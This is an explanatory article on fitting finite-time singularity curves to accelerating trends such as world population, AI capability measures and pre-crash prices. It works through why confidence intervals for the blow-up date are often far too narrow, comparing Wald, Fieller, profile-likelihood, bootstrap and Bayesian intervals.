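# Confidence Intervals for Singularity Dates Fitted to Accelerating Trends

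## Growth curves that reach infinity on a date

A finite-time singularity is a point at which a curve goes to infinity on a definite date. Forecasters have fitted such curves to world population, economic output and AI progress, and have used the resulting date to forecast a "singularity", a sharp break with the past. Because the data are imperfect, the date is an estimate, usually given with a range of uncertainty. In an early and famous example, *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) estimated that world population would go to infinity in AD 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years.

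In the estimate 2026.87 ± 5.50, the first number corresponds to 13 November 2026. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) notes that 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday. The margin of 5.50 years could mean that something would probably happen between 2021 and 2032. It could also have a much narrower meaning, describing only how precisely the population record determines one constant in a formula. Telling which meaning is correct requires the formula and some statistics.

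### Three growth laws

Let y stand for the quantity that grows and t for time. In exponential growth y rises at a constant percentage rate r:

dy/dt = r·y, with the solution y = y₀·e^(rt),

where y₀ is the value at time zero. The doubling time is ln 2/r, so a quantity that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, whether it is small or large. However long this goes on, y is finite on every date.

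Now suppose that the percentage rate itself rises in proportion to y. Then the growth of y depends on its square:

dy/dt = y²/k,

with k a positive constant. Dividing both sides by y² leaves 1/k on the right. The left side becomes (1/y²)·dy/dt, which is the rate of change of −1/y. So the equation amounts to

d(1/y)/dt = −1/k.

The reciprocal of y falls by the same amount every year. A positive number that falls by the same amount every year must reach zero, and the date on which it does so is the blow-up date, t_s. Before then 1/y = (t_s − t)/k, and turning this over gives the simple hyperbola:

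y = k/(t_s − t).

If y has the value y₀ at time t₀, then t_s = t₀ + k/y₀. The date therefore depends on the starting value as well as the growth law, so it cannot be calculated from the law without data.

Each doubling takes half the time remaining before t_s, because y equals k/T when T years remain and reaches twice that value when T/2 years remain. A century before t_s, the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after it 25, then 12.5, and so on. These lengths add up to exactly 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into the century. The percentage growth rate is 1/(t_s − t), which is 1% a year with a century to go and 10% with a decade to go.

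Von Foerster and colleagues started from a more general law, and they had an argument for it. Animals that cannot communicate compete with one another, so crowding slows their growth. People can form coalitions against nature, so each person's contribution to growth might rise, weakly, with the number of people. In symbols,

dy/dt = c·y^(1+1/q),

with c and q positive constants. The same manipulation works here: y^(−1/q) falls at the constant rate c/q, hits zero at t_s, and the solution is

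y = k/(t_s − t)^q, where k = (q/c)^q.

The exponent q determines how abruptly the curve diverges. When q = 1, the curve is a simple hyperbola (the 1960 fit estimated q as 0.990). Each doubling takes a fraction 1 − 2^(−1/q) of the time remaining before the curve diverges, which is 75% for q = ½ and 29% for q = 2.

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that a curve has a blow-up date if its relative growth rate rises with any positive power of y, however small. The equation dy/dt = r·y^1.1 therefore has a t_s and dy/dt = r·y does not, although their solutions can look much alike over a modest stretch of noisy data. Acceleration alone does not guarantee a blow-up date. If dy/dt = r·y·ln y and y starts above 1, y grows superexponentially but not hyperbolically. Its logarithm grows exponentially and its doubling time keeps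 shrinking, but y never reaches infinity.

A growth law can also combine exponential and hyperbolic terms. Yakovenko uses dN/dt = N/T + N²/C, where N is population and T and C are constants. Growth is nearly exponential while N is small, but the squared term dominates once N is large, and the curve then heads for a blow-up date. The early part of the curve gives little indication of that date.

### The reciprocal plot

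On an ordinary graph a hyperbola looks steep, and you can't see where it goes vertical. If you plot 1/y against time instead, the points should lie on a straight line with slope −1/k that crosses zero at t_s, because 1/y = (t_s − t)/k.

A made-up quantity that was 10 in 1900 and 20 in 1950 has reciprocals of 0.10 and 0.05, and a straight line through them reaches zero in 2000. If the 1950 value were measured 5% too low, at 19, the line would reach zero in mid-2005. A measurement 5% too high would move the date to 1995. Errors in y therefore cause errors in the date, and the uncertainty range is meant to show how large those date errors are likely to be.

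Yakovenko drew this graph for world population, found a nearly straight line from about 1800, and extended it to zero in 2030. Physicists use the same method for quantities that diverge at a phase transition, but Yakovenko knew of no demographic paper that had tried it. The graph also helps readers spot a failing trend early. Population figures after 2000 bend above the line, which is much easier to see than a slight shortfall on a curve that is still climbing.

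The graph is straight only if q = 1. For any other exponent, one must plot y^(−1/q), which requires knowing q. The usual alternative is to plot the logarithm of y against the logarithm of the remaining time, which gives a straight line with slope −q but requires knowing t_s. When Johansen and Sornette had a computer search for the exponent and the date together, they found that many combinations fitted the population record about equally well, so they fixed the date at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn and looked at each fit.

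### What happens at t_s

At t_s the formula divides by zero, and after t_s the simple hyperbola gives a negative population. Since a real population can't be infinite or negative, the model must stop describing it some time before t_s. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to argue for birth control. The predicted day has now passed. Population has been below the curve since about 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

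Johansen and Sornette treat singularities as idealisations that never occur in nature but that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". The mathematics supports only the weaker claim that the formula must fail by t_s. A gentle levelling-off of growth would be as consistent with that as a collapse or a technological revolution.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) starts from a growth law in which the rate rises exponentially with y, by a factor e^(Ky), and approximates that factor as 1 + Ky. This gives the same mixed equation that Yakovenko uses, which approaches von Foerster's hyperbola near its blow-up date. But the approximation is good only while Ky is much smaller than 1, and y is large near the blow-up date. The hyperbola's date is therefore a product of the approximation where it is least accurate. The original law blows up sooner, because e^(Ky) is larger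 than 1 + Ky.

### What "plus or minus" means

Each choice of k, q and t_s defines a curve that gives a value of y for every date in the record. A residual is the difference between an observed value and the curve's value on the same date. The method of least squares finds the k, q and t_s that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. The 1960 paper's date of 2026.87 came from this method.

Likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a given curve and error assumption, considered as the curve's parameters vary. A high likelihood for t_s = 2030 means that the data would be unsurprising if the date were 2030, not that 2030 is probable. When the errors are independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped) with known standard deviations, maximising the likelihood is the same as least squares with each residual divided by its error's standard deviation, as Cowan and Lista (2025) explain in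 *Statistics*, a chapter of the Particle Data Group's physics review.

A second set of population estimates, with different mistakes in them, would have given a somewhat different date. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation, as the standard deviation of the estimate over imagined repetitions of the data. Because we can't observe those repetitions, we usually calculate the standard error from how quickly the likelihood drops as the parameters move away from their best values, with a faster drop giving a smaller standard error.

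A confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure with a known success rate, called its coverage. If we apply a 95% procedure to many data sets, 95% of the intervals should contain the true value, which stays fixed while the intervals vary. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the stated coverage holds only when every assumption behind the calculation is correct, including unstated ones.

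The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is the probability, before the data are in, that the procedure will produce an interval containing the true date. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* explains that the theory assigns no such probability to an interval already computed, such as 2021 to 2032. Saying that this interval has a 95% chance of containing the true date is a very common mistake. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings of statistical results in every group, including statisticians and methodology teachers.

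Someone who wants a probability for the date itself needs a Bayesian calculation. It combines a prior, which is a distribution of belief about t_s before seeing the data, with the likelihood to give a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. Most readers want this kind of interval, but it depends on the prior, which can matter a lot when there are few data points.

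Von Foerster and colleagues do not give a confidence level for their figure of ±5.50 years. If it is one standard error and the estimate is roughly Gaussian, 2021 to 2032 is about a 68% interval and 2016 to 2038 is the 95% interval. If it is a 95% margin, the standard error is under three years. They also put the accuracy of the forecast at "approximately 10 years", which fits the standard-error reading a little better, but that is a guess. On both readings, the figure measures the uncertainty in t_s as a constant in a hyperbola.

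### Three kinds of uncertainty

A blow-up date is uncertain because the curve's parameters are uncertain, the chosen curve may be wrong, and the trend may not continue. The usual interval covers only the uncertainty in the parameters. Free Range Stats' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) makes this point about confidence intervals in general, which assume that the model is right and will stay right.

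A confidence interval can be narrow even when the fitted curve is a bad choice. *Errors on Errors* (Cowan, 2025) gives a simple example of this problem with averages. The measurements 9 ± 1 and 11 ± 1 have a least-squares average of 10 ± 0.71. So do 5 ± 1 and 15 ± 1, although these disagree so much that the assumption of a single true value is almost certainly wrong. A hyperbola that fits badly can have a precise t_s for the same reason. In the example, estimating the error size from the scatter would widen the margin, but it would still assume one true value.

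*Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) describes the standard practice, in which analysts search the data for the best model and then calculate as if they had known it was correct, though having to search suggests they did not. This is a problem for growth curves because q = 1 and q = 1.5 may both fit past data but imply different dates.

More data can help in choosing a curve, but they help much less in judging whether the trend will continue, since a curve that describes the past perfectly may stop holding next year. Draper's main example is a 1980 forecast of oil prices, for which a group of 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford ran ten models under twelve scenarios. Under the scenario they regarded as a plausible middle case, the models' average for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, with an implied 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. The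 range allowed for disagreement among the ten models, which most published blow-up dates do not. But it did not allow for the possibility that conditions would follow one of the other eleven scenarios, and one of those resembled what happened. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, reports that in Draper's analysis only about 20% of the total variance came from uncertainty about the future within a chosen model, which is normally the only part that analysts count.

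Ordinary short-range forecasting has the same weakness in milder form. Hyndsight's *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) reports that nominal 95% prediction intervals from a standard family of smoothing models contained the later value only 71% to 87% of the time. Prediction intervals are meant to contain a future observation. An interval for t_s is a confidence interval for a parameter, but people read it as a prediction interval for an event.

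The oil price might have followed the models, but a hyperbola cannot hold all the way to its own t_s, so the trend is certain to break before then and the only open question is how long before. By Johansen and Sornette's figures, the percentage growth rate of world population peaked around 1970, roughly 57 years before von Foerster's date and 51 years before the printed margin begins. On the fitted curve, the growth rate should have kept rising until t_s.

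## Why a diverging curve gives a narrow interval

When von Foerster and colleagues published their forecast in 1960, the blow-up date t_s lay about 67 years ahead, so ±5.50 years was about 8% of the remaining time. The margin is this small, even though population figures for past centuries are rough, because moving t_s by a few years changes the hyperbola's latest values a lot while hardly changing its early part. Most dates therefore fit the recent population figures badly, and only a narrow range remains.

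### One observation

Let T = t_s − t stand for the remaining time, so that the simple hyperbola is y = k/T. Differentiating with respect to t_s, while treating t and k as constants, gives

∂y/∂t_s = −k/(t_s − t)² = −k/T².

The minus sign means that a later blow-up date puts the curve lower today. Because of the square, a one-year shift in t_s changes y nine times as much with 10 years remaining as with 30. Part of this is simply that y is larger near t_s. Dividing by y gives the proportional effect:

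(1/y)·∂y/∂t_s = −1/T.

So a one-year shift changes the curve by about 3% where 30 years remain and by about 10% where 10 years remain.

Now suppose that we somehow know k and have a single observation of y. The date is then t_s = t + k/y. If y is 5% too high, k/y is about 5% too low, and k/y is the remaining time. Therefore

standard error of t_s ≈ (relative standard error of y) × (remaining time).

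With a 5% error in y and 8 years left, the standard error of the date is 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 years, or about five months. With 80 years left, the same 5% error gives a standard error of 4 years. The estimate therefore becomes more precise as t_s approaches, even if measurements of y don't improve. If the absolute error in y stays constant while y grows, the standard error of the date falls even faster, in proportion to the square of the remaining time.

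The five-month margin comes entirely from one ordinary measurement and the assumption that y = k/T with a known k, although it sounds like detailed knowledge of when something will happen.

### Which observations matter most

Each independent observation contributes information about t_s, and the standard error is one over the square root of the total. If we know k, an observation's contribution is the square of its sensitivity to t_s divided by the square of its error. This is proportional to 1/T² if the relative error is constant, and to 1/T⁴ if the absolute error is constant.

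In an example with 20 yearly observations, made from 29 to 10 years before t_s, the shares of the information are as follows.

| Observations | Constant relative error | Constant absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last one | 14% | 27% |
| Last five | 51% | 74% |
| Earliest ten | 24% | 9% |

If the absolute error is constant, the last five points supply three-quarters of the information, and the first decade of the record has almost no effect. The date depends mostly on the end of the series in both columns, but the analyst's choice of error scale determines how much.

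People often choose an error model without noticing. Least squares on the raw values assumes a constant absolute error, while least squares on the logarithms assumes a constant relative one. This issue came up in a 2025 exchange about the time horizon, a measure of AI ability from the evaluation organisation METR, defined as the time humans take to complete tasks that a model completes with a given success rate. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* fitted hyperbolas to the raw values and an exponential to the logarithms. In *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than*, gjm pointed out that a fit to logarithms looks good where the values are small and bad where they are large. A commenter on the original post had suggested measuring errors in logarithms, so that the result would be "less dominated by the last few points".

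A dispute about stock-market crashes involved the same concentration of information. Some physicists fit prices before a crash with log-periodic curves, which are power laws with oscillations that speed up towards t_s. A critic, Feigenbaum, found that the evidence for the oscillations before the 1987 crash disappeared when he removed the last year of data. Sornette and Johansen, in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, replied that it is naive to test a diverging power law without the data closest to the divergence, which are the most important part, so removing the last 15% of the record removes much more than 15% of the information. That seems statistically right to me, but it doesn't help a forecaster much, because someone making a prediction a year before the crash would not have had the last year of data either.

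### Twenty points, worked through

So far we have assumed that k is known and that the exponent q is exactly 1. In practice a forecaster usually has to estimate at least one of them, which can make the interval much wider.

Keep the same 20 observations, with 10 to 29 years remaining. Let the true exponent be 1, and give each observation an independent 5% error. Taking logarithms of y = k/T^q gives

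ln y = ln k − q·ln T.

Near the true values, small changes in the three parameters change the curve by

change in ln y ≈ Δ(ln k) − (1/T)·Δt_s − (ln T)·Δq.

A change in k shifts all the points equally, a change in t_s shifts them in proportion to 1/T, and a change in q shifts them in proportion to ln T. We can estimate t_s only from the part of the 1/T pattern that changes in k and q cannot reproduce.

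If we know both k and q, we can use the whole pattern to estimate t_s. The sum of 1/T² over the 20 points is 0.0713, so the standard error of t_s is 0.05/√0.0713, or 0.19 years.

If we have to estimate k, changing k can absorb any shift common to all the points, so only the variation of 1/T around its average of 0.0566 still helps determine the singularity date. The sum of the squared deviations from that average is 0.00712, a tenth of the previous sum, and the standard error rises to 0.59 years.

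If we have to estimate q as well, we also lose the part of the 1/T pattern that is correlated with ln T. Over this range, the squared correlation between the two is 0.979, which leaves about 2% of 0.00712, or 0.000151. The standard error becomes 0.05/√0.000151, which is 4.1 years.

| Estimated from the data | Sum of squares left for t_s | Standard error of t_s | Shift in t_s if the last value is 5% too low |
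| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t_s only | 0.0713 | 0.19 years | 0.07 years later |
| t_s and k | 0.00712 | 0.59 years | 0.3 years later |
| t_s, k and q | 0.000151 | 4.1 years | 2.5 years later |

The three rows have equally good observations but differ in how much the analyst claims to know beforehand, which changes the standard error by a factor of more than 20. An approximate 95% interval, at 1.96 standard errors, is ±0.4 years in the first row, ±1.2 in the second and ±8 in the third. The third interval is not very informative when the true date is only 10 years away.

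Each row gets the date from a different feature of the data, which also explains the jump. If we know k and q, the level of y gives the remaining time. If we know only q, we have to use the growth rate, which is q/T and rises from 3.4% to 10% a year over these 20 points. If we know neither, we have to measure how fast the growth rate is itself rising, which is much harder with noisy data.

The last column of the table shows how much a single bad measurement moves the date when the other 19 points lie exactly on the true curve. With all three parameters free, a final value 5% too low moves the date 2.5 years later, and one 5% too high moves it 2.0 years earlier. A 5% error is ordinary, since we assumed a standard deviation of 5% for every point, so one more year of data could easily move the published date by a couple of years.

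### Why the exponent and the date are hard to separate

The data determine the growth rate q/T well. Raising both q and the remaining time T by 10% leaves it unchanged. The two changes can't cancel exactly at every point, because adding a fixed number of years to T is a larger proportional change late in the record than early in it, but they approximately cancel over a limited stretch.

Suppose an analyst fits the 20 points with q fixed at 1.1, when the true value is 1. The best-fitting date is about 1.7 years too late. The fitted curve stays within about 1% of the true one at every observation, a difference too small to see when the data have 5% errors. The analyst would calculate a standard error of about 0.66 years and report a 95% interval of ±1.3 years. That interval would contain the true date less than a third of the time.

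Cowan and Lista give the general rule that if two estimates have correlation ρ, fixing one multiplies the standard error of the other by √(1 − ρ²). For the date and exponent in the example, ρ is about 0.99 and the multiplier is about 0.15, which reduces the standard error of the date from 4.1 years to 0.59. Fixing q is reasonable if the value has independent support, such as a well-tested physical theory. If the analyst chose q because it fitted well, or because 1 is a round number, most of the reduction in the error is unjustified.

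World population illustrates the trade-off. Johansen and Sornette fitted the years 0 to 1998 with the date left free and got 2078, with an exponent of about 1.9. The 1960 fit had given 2026.87 and 0.990. The dates are 51 years apart, but the curves imply nearly the same growth rate for 1970, 1.9/108 = 1.76% and 0.99/56.87 = 1.74%. The two fits used different data, so this isn't a clean comparison. The curves differ more in the distant past, with growth rates of 0.09% and 0.05% a year in AD 0, but the population estimates are also worst there. The problem was milder in the time-horizon post, where each extra unit of q moved the date about six months later.

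An unknown exponent also widens the range of forecasts in simulations of volcanic eruptions, where earthquakes often become more frequent as the eruption approaches. *The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes* (2013) used 500-day sequences generated from a diverging power law, so the only error came from estimating the parameters from one random history. With 25 days to go, the middle 90% of forecasts ran from 8 days early to 12 days late when the exponent was known, and from 18 days early to 54 days late when it was unknown.

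More complicated curves make this worse. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, examined a seven-parameter curve for stock prices in which the slope, rather than the price, becomes infinite at t_s. They called combinations of parameters "sloppy" if they can change a great deal with almost no effect on the fit. For the Hong Kong market before its 1987 crash, the fit was at least a billion times more sensitive to the best-determined combination than to the worst-determined one, and t_s was among the sloppiest parameters. They argue that this explains why adding or deleting one data point can sometimes change the diagnosis of a bubble.

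Brée and colleagues then generated 1,000 artificial price histories from the curve itself, adding noise like that of the real market, including errors that carried over from day to day. The average estimate of t_s settled on the true value about 60 trading days before the crash. But a forecaster has only one history, and the estimates from individual histories had a standard deviation of about half the remaining time. An approximate 95% interval therefore runs from the day of the forecast to twice the remaining time, so the crash could come on almost any day. Even this test favoured the method, because the curve had generated the data and Brée and colleagues had picked a crash that it fitted unusually well. They concluded that the narrower windows in published forecasts were probably too optimistic.

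A curve can also fit the data almost equally well with two separate dates. Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016), in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, fitted a curve of the same family to 180 days of the Shanghai stock index, ending on 12 June 2015. One solution put t_s in early July and another put it on 18 June, with sums of squared errors of 0.0597 and 0.0604. Reporting only the July date, with a standard error based on the shape of the fit around it, would have left out the June solution. They also warn that treating the remaining parameters as known can overstate the information about t_s, as happened between the third and second rows of the table above.

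### Early dates and late dates

The late misses in the volcano simulations were three times as large as the early ones. This lopsidedness is built into diverging curves.

If y was finite at the last observation, the blow-up date t_s must come after it, which sets a hard limit on how early t_s can be. As a trial date moves back toward the last observation, the curve's value at that observation goes to infinity, so the fit worsens very quickly. There is no such limit on how late t_s can be. A later t_s makes the curve straighter, and refitting the other parameters can make up for most of the change.

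For the 20-point example, the table below gives the misfit at various trial dates when the observations lie exactly on the true curve. The misfit is the sum of squared residuals after refitting k for each date, with each residual divided by the 5% error before squaring. The usual 95% interval for one parameter includes the dates at which the misfit is less than 3.84 above its minimum, which is zero here.

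| Trial date | Misfit with q fixed at 1 | Misfit with q refitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 years too early | 938 | 21.5 |
| 5 years too early | 160 | 3.5 |
| 5 years too late | 41 | 0.9 |
| 10 years too late | 108 | 2.2 |
| 20 years too late | 228 | 4.7 |
| Never | 801 | 16 |

In both columns, a date 5 years too early fits about four times as badly as a date 5 years too late. When we refit q, the acceptable dates run from about 5 years early to about 16 years late. The symmetric interval of ±8 years is therefore too wide on the early side and much too narrow on the late side. Other interval procedures handle this asymmetry better.

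The last row shows the limit as t_s goes to infinity. If we refit q, it grows along with t_s, their ratio approaches a constant, and the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. In this example, the exponential fits better than a singularity date 8 years too early. Larger errors would make it hard to reject. Doubling the errors to 10% divides every misfit by four, which reduces the exponential's misfit from 16 to 4, barely above the conventional threshold.

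Adding a constant to the curve has a similar effect. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a tongue-in-cheek but fairly careful blog post from 2026, fitted y = k/(t_s − t) + c to five measures related to AI progress. If t_s is far in the future, this curve is close to a straight line over the range of the data, and a straight line fitted most of the series well. When the post combined the errors of all five series, the best-fitting date was always the latest one the search allowed. Fitted separately, only one series, a count of research papers about "emergent" behaviour, had a best-fitting date before that limit. Without that series, the combined date was again the latest one allowed.

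A straight-line fit to reciprocals can violate the early limit by crossing zero before the last observation, because ordinary regression does not require the remaining time to be positive. Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, applied the standard straight-line method to the earthquakes before the 1989 eruption of Mount Etna. It routinely gave an eruption date earlier than the day of the forecast. This happened because the regression assumes Gaussian errors, and the errors are no longer Gaussian after one takes the reciprocal.

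### When the narrow interval is correct

If growth follows y = k/T and the errors are independent and about 5%, the narrow interval of ±1.2 years in the 20-point example has its stated 95% coverage. A diverging curve carries a lot of information about its blow-up date, and someone who knows the form of the curve is right to use that information.

This works in some systems. When Bell and colleagues replaced the straight-line method with one that matched the errors, and supplied the correct exponent, forecasts for their simulated sequences converged on the true failure time and the average error was close to zero. Laboratory compression tests give a similar result, with stress in place of time. In *Compressive failure as a critical transition* (2018), the fitted point of divergence was sometimes above and sometimes below the observed failure stress, and the average overestimate for any given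 material and sample size was at most 3%.

*Complex-time singular structure of the 1D Hou-Luo model* (2026) tested a power-law fit on synthetic simulation data for a simplified fluid model with a known blow-up time. At a resolution of 64 or more, the fit recovered that time to six significant digits. The exponent stabilized equally well only at a resolution of at least 1,024, and even then its magnitude was about 1.01, compared with about 1.51 for the singularity built into the data. The fit used only the largest value in the fluid, whose position drifts as the blow-up approaches.

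Successful cases tend to have data from very close to the divergence, and these data greatly reduce the uncertainty in t_s. Suppose we extend the 20-point example by nine more yearly observations, so that the last comes one year before t_s. The squared correlation between 1/T and ln T falls from 0.98 to 0.77, because the two patterns differ considerably when T is small. With k and q both unknown, the standard error of t_s drops from 4.1 years to 0.10.

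The nine additional points make the estimated date about forty times more precise, mostly because they are close to t_s. A laboratory can collect such points by squeezing the sample until it breaks. There are no such points for world population, because its growth stopped following the hyperbola decades before t_s.

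## Ways to compute an interval for the date

In the 20-point example, the standard error gave an interval of ±8 years, while the misfit at each trial date gave one from 5 years early to 16 years late. Other procedures give different intervals. In the comparison below, the errors remain at 5% and the observations lie exactly on the true curve, so the best-fitting date is correct and any disagreement comes from the procedures alone. All the intervals are nominally 95%, and k is unknown throughout.

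| Procedure | Exponent known to be 1 | Exponent estimated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wald | 1.2 years early to 1.2 late | 8 years early to 8 late |
| Fieller | 1.1 early to 1.2 late | does not apply |
| Profile likelihood | 1.1 early to 1.3 late | 5 early to 16 late |
| Percentile bootstrap | 1.1 early to 1.2 late | 5 early to 17 late |
| Bayesian, every date in the 100 years after the last observation equally likely beforehand | 1.0 early to 1.3 late | 4 early to 45 late |

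The choice of procedure hardly matters if we know the exponent, but if we have to estimate it, the interval's late limit can be anywhere from 8 to 45 years after the true date, depending on the procedure.

### Wald intervals

A Wald interval is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error:

t_s ± 1.96 × SE(t_s).

The standard error usually comes from the delta method, which replaces the model with a straight-line approximation near the best-fitting parameters. Suppose we fit a straight line to the reciprocals, 1/y = a − bt, so that t_s = a/b. Let V_a and V_b be the variances of the estimates of a and b, and C their covariance. The delta method gives

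SE(t_s) ≈ √(V_a − 2t_s·C + t_s²·V_b) / b.

In the example this is the 0.59 years found earlier, and the same method applied to the three-parameter curve gives the 4.1.

The approximation has to hold across the whole width of the interval. That is reasonable for ±1.2 years but not for ±8, which is most of the 10 years remaining. As a result, the same data, fit and formula give different intervals depending on how we write the date. We could just as well compute a Wald interval for the logarithm of the remaining time and convert it back, which would give limits of 4.5 and 22 years after the last observation instead of 2 and 18. Using the reciprocal of the remaining time would give 5.6 and 49 years.

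The logarithm is probably the best of these choices because it can't give a negative remaining time. If the errors were 10% instead of 5%, the lower limit of the ordinary version would fall six years before the last observation, when y was still finite.

### Fieller intervals

The statistician E. C. Fieller found an exact method for computing a confidence interval for a ratio of two normally distributed estimates, such as a/b. The method tests each possible date separately, so it doesn't need the straight-line approximation.

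Pick a trial date τ. The fitted line has height a − bτ on that date. If τ is the true blow-up date, the true line is at zero there, so the fitted height is pure estimation error, with variance V_a − 2τC + τ²V_b. We keep τ if the height is within c standard errors of zero, where c = 1.96 for a 95% set:

(a − bτ)² ≤ c²(V_a − 2τC + τ²V_b).

Collecting the powers of τ gives

(b² − c²V_b)τ² − 2(ab − c²C)τ + (a² − c²V_a) ≤ 0.

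If b² is greater than c²V_b, meaning that the slope b is more than c standard errors from zero, the left side is a parabola that opens upwards. It is negative only between its two roots, so the set is an ordinary interval. Otherwise the slope is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the parabola opens downwards. The inequality then holds for every sufficiently late date, so the set has no upper limit. Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, derives the same set for ratios of regression coefficients, using a slightly larger multiplier when the size of the errors has to be estimated from the data.

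On the reciprocal plot, the Fieller set is the part of the time axis inside the 95% confidence band around the fitted line. The band widens with distance from the data. If the slope is too uncertain, the band's upper edge turns upwards before it reaches zero, and the set has no latest date.

The regression needs weights because the reciprocals become more precise in absolute terms as y grows. An error of 5% in y, for example, produces an error of about 5% in 1/y, which is a smaller amount when y is large. The weights should be proportional to y² if the percentage error in y is constant, or to y⁴ if the absolute error is constant. Without weights, the true standard error of the date in the example rises from 0.59 to 0.70 years, and ordinary regression output would show about 0.80. The weights should preferably be calculated from the fitted curve rather than the observed values. A y that is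 too high by chance has a low reciprocal, and weighting by the observed value would give that point extra influence.

With all 20 points, the slope is 28 standard errors from zero and the Fieller interval is almost the same as the Wald interval. With only the earliest five observations, made 29 to 25 years before t_s, the slope is 2.3 standard errors from zero, which most people would call significant. The Wald interval is then ±22 years, but the Fieller interval runs from 12 years early to 136 years late.

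If we drop the most recent of those five points, the slope is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. The Fieller set then contains every date from 11 years after the last observation onwards, and every date more than 135 years before it. The past dates are included because the data can't rule out a negative slope, in which case y is falling and the line meets zero in the past. A forecaster who is sure that y is growing can discard those dates, but the remaining interval still has no upper limit.

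*Ratios* (Franz, 2007) gives a real example from published laboratory data. The denominator of one ratio was barely distinguishable from zero, so Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while every other method gave one below 10. In simulations, Fieller's method had close to 95% coverage everywhere. The delta method was also accurate when the denominator's standard error was less than about a third of its value. For the singularity date, the denominator is the slope, whose standard error is 4% of its value with 20 points and 43% with five. The one-third threshold therefore correctly marks the Wald interval as unreliable in the five-point case.

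A cruder method, which doesn't need the covariance, is to divide a 97.5% interval for the numerator by a 97.5% interval for the denominator. Von Luxburg and Franz (2007) show in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* that the resulting set has at least 95% coverage. For the 20 points, the set runs from 1.6 years early to 1.8 years late if we count time from the moment at which the errors in a and b are uncorrelated. This is about 45% wider than Fieller's interval, but the method doesn't require the two estimates to be jointly normal.

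### Why some intervals have to be infinite

An unbounded interval is not necessarily a defect, because no procedure that always gives a finite interval for the date can have guaranteed coverage. Gleser and Hwang (1987) proved this in *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter* for a class of problems that includes inverse regression, where we fit a line and estimate when it reaches a given height. Finding when 1/y reaches zero is a problem of this kind.

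Dufour extended the result to a much wider range of models, under three main conditions:

- The quantity of interest can be arbitrarily large.
- The model allows cases in which the data cannot identify that quantity, or cases arbitrarily close to them.
- The probability distribution of the data changes continuously as we approach those cases.

Under these conditions, a valid 95% procedure must return an unbounded set about 95% of the time when the truth is close to a case where the date is unidentified. If the same data sets are also possible under all parameter values in the model, as with normal errors, the procedure must have some chance of returning an unbounded set whatever the truth is. A procedure that always returns a finite interval has a minimum coverage of zero.

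A procedure that always gives a finite latest date for the blow-up can't guarantee any positive level of coverage. Suppose first that growth is really exponential. In 99% of samples, the latest date will be before some particular year, perhaps 5000. Now suppose instead that growth follows a diverging curve with its blow-up date, t_s, in the year 1,000,000. A few decades of noisy data from this curve look just like data from an exponential, so the procedure will still give a latest date before 5000 about 99% of the time, and each of those intervals will miss the true date. Moving t_s further away brings the coverage as close to zero as we like.

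Zero coverage is the worst case over everything the model allows, and coverage can be higher in a particular application. With 20 points and a known exponent, the Wald interval's coverage is close to the stated 95%. But a forecaster can't tell which case applies, because the coverage depends on the unknown t_s. Assuming that the slope isn't zero doesn't help, since it could still be arbitrarily close to zero. The forecaster would need outside knowledge that the slope is well away from zero.

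More data don't remove the problem in principle. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, point out that in models with errors in the variables, finite intervals have zero minimum coverage at any fixed sample size. But more data can make the slope clear enough that the cases with poor coverage are irrelevant to the problem at hand.

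### Profile likelihood intervals

Fieller's method needs a straight line, so it needs a known exponent. The profile likelihood also tests each date, but it works for any curve. It uses the misfit from the earlier table of trial dates:

M(t_s) = minimum over k and q of Σ[ln y_i − ln k + q·ln(t_s − t_i)]² / σ²,

where σ is the relative error. If we know σ, the threshold is again 3.84 above the minimum, from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

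If we have to estimate σ from the scatter around the curve, the condition becomes

S(t_s) ≤ S_min × [1 + F/(n − p)],

where S is the sum of squared residuals, n the number of observations and p the number of fitted parameters. F is the 95% point of the F distribution with 1 and n − p degrees of freedom. For 20 observations and three parameters it is 4.45. If the estimated scatter happened to be exactly 5%, this larger threshold would move the late limit in the example from 16 to about 19 years late.

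The profile interval is the same whether we write the date as t_s, as the remaining time or as the logarithm of the remaining time, because the misfit at a given date doesn't change. The interval can be lopsided, split into separate pieces or unbounded. Its coverage is only approximate for a nonlinear curve, since the chi-squared and F thresholds are exact only for models that are linear in their parameters.

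The choice of threshold, which few readers would check, can determine whether a published interval has an upper limit. With errors of 10%, the chi-squared threshold only just excludes an ordinary exponential, and the latest acceptable date is several centuries away. The F threshold of 4.45 includes the exponential, so the interval has no upper limit.

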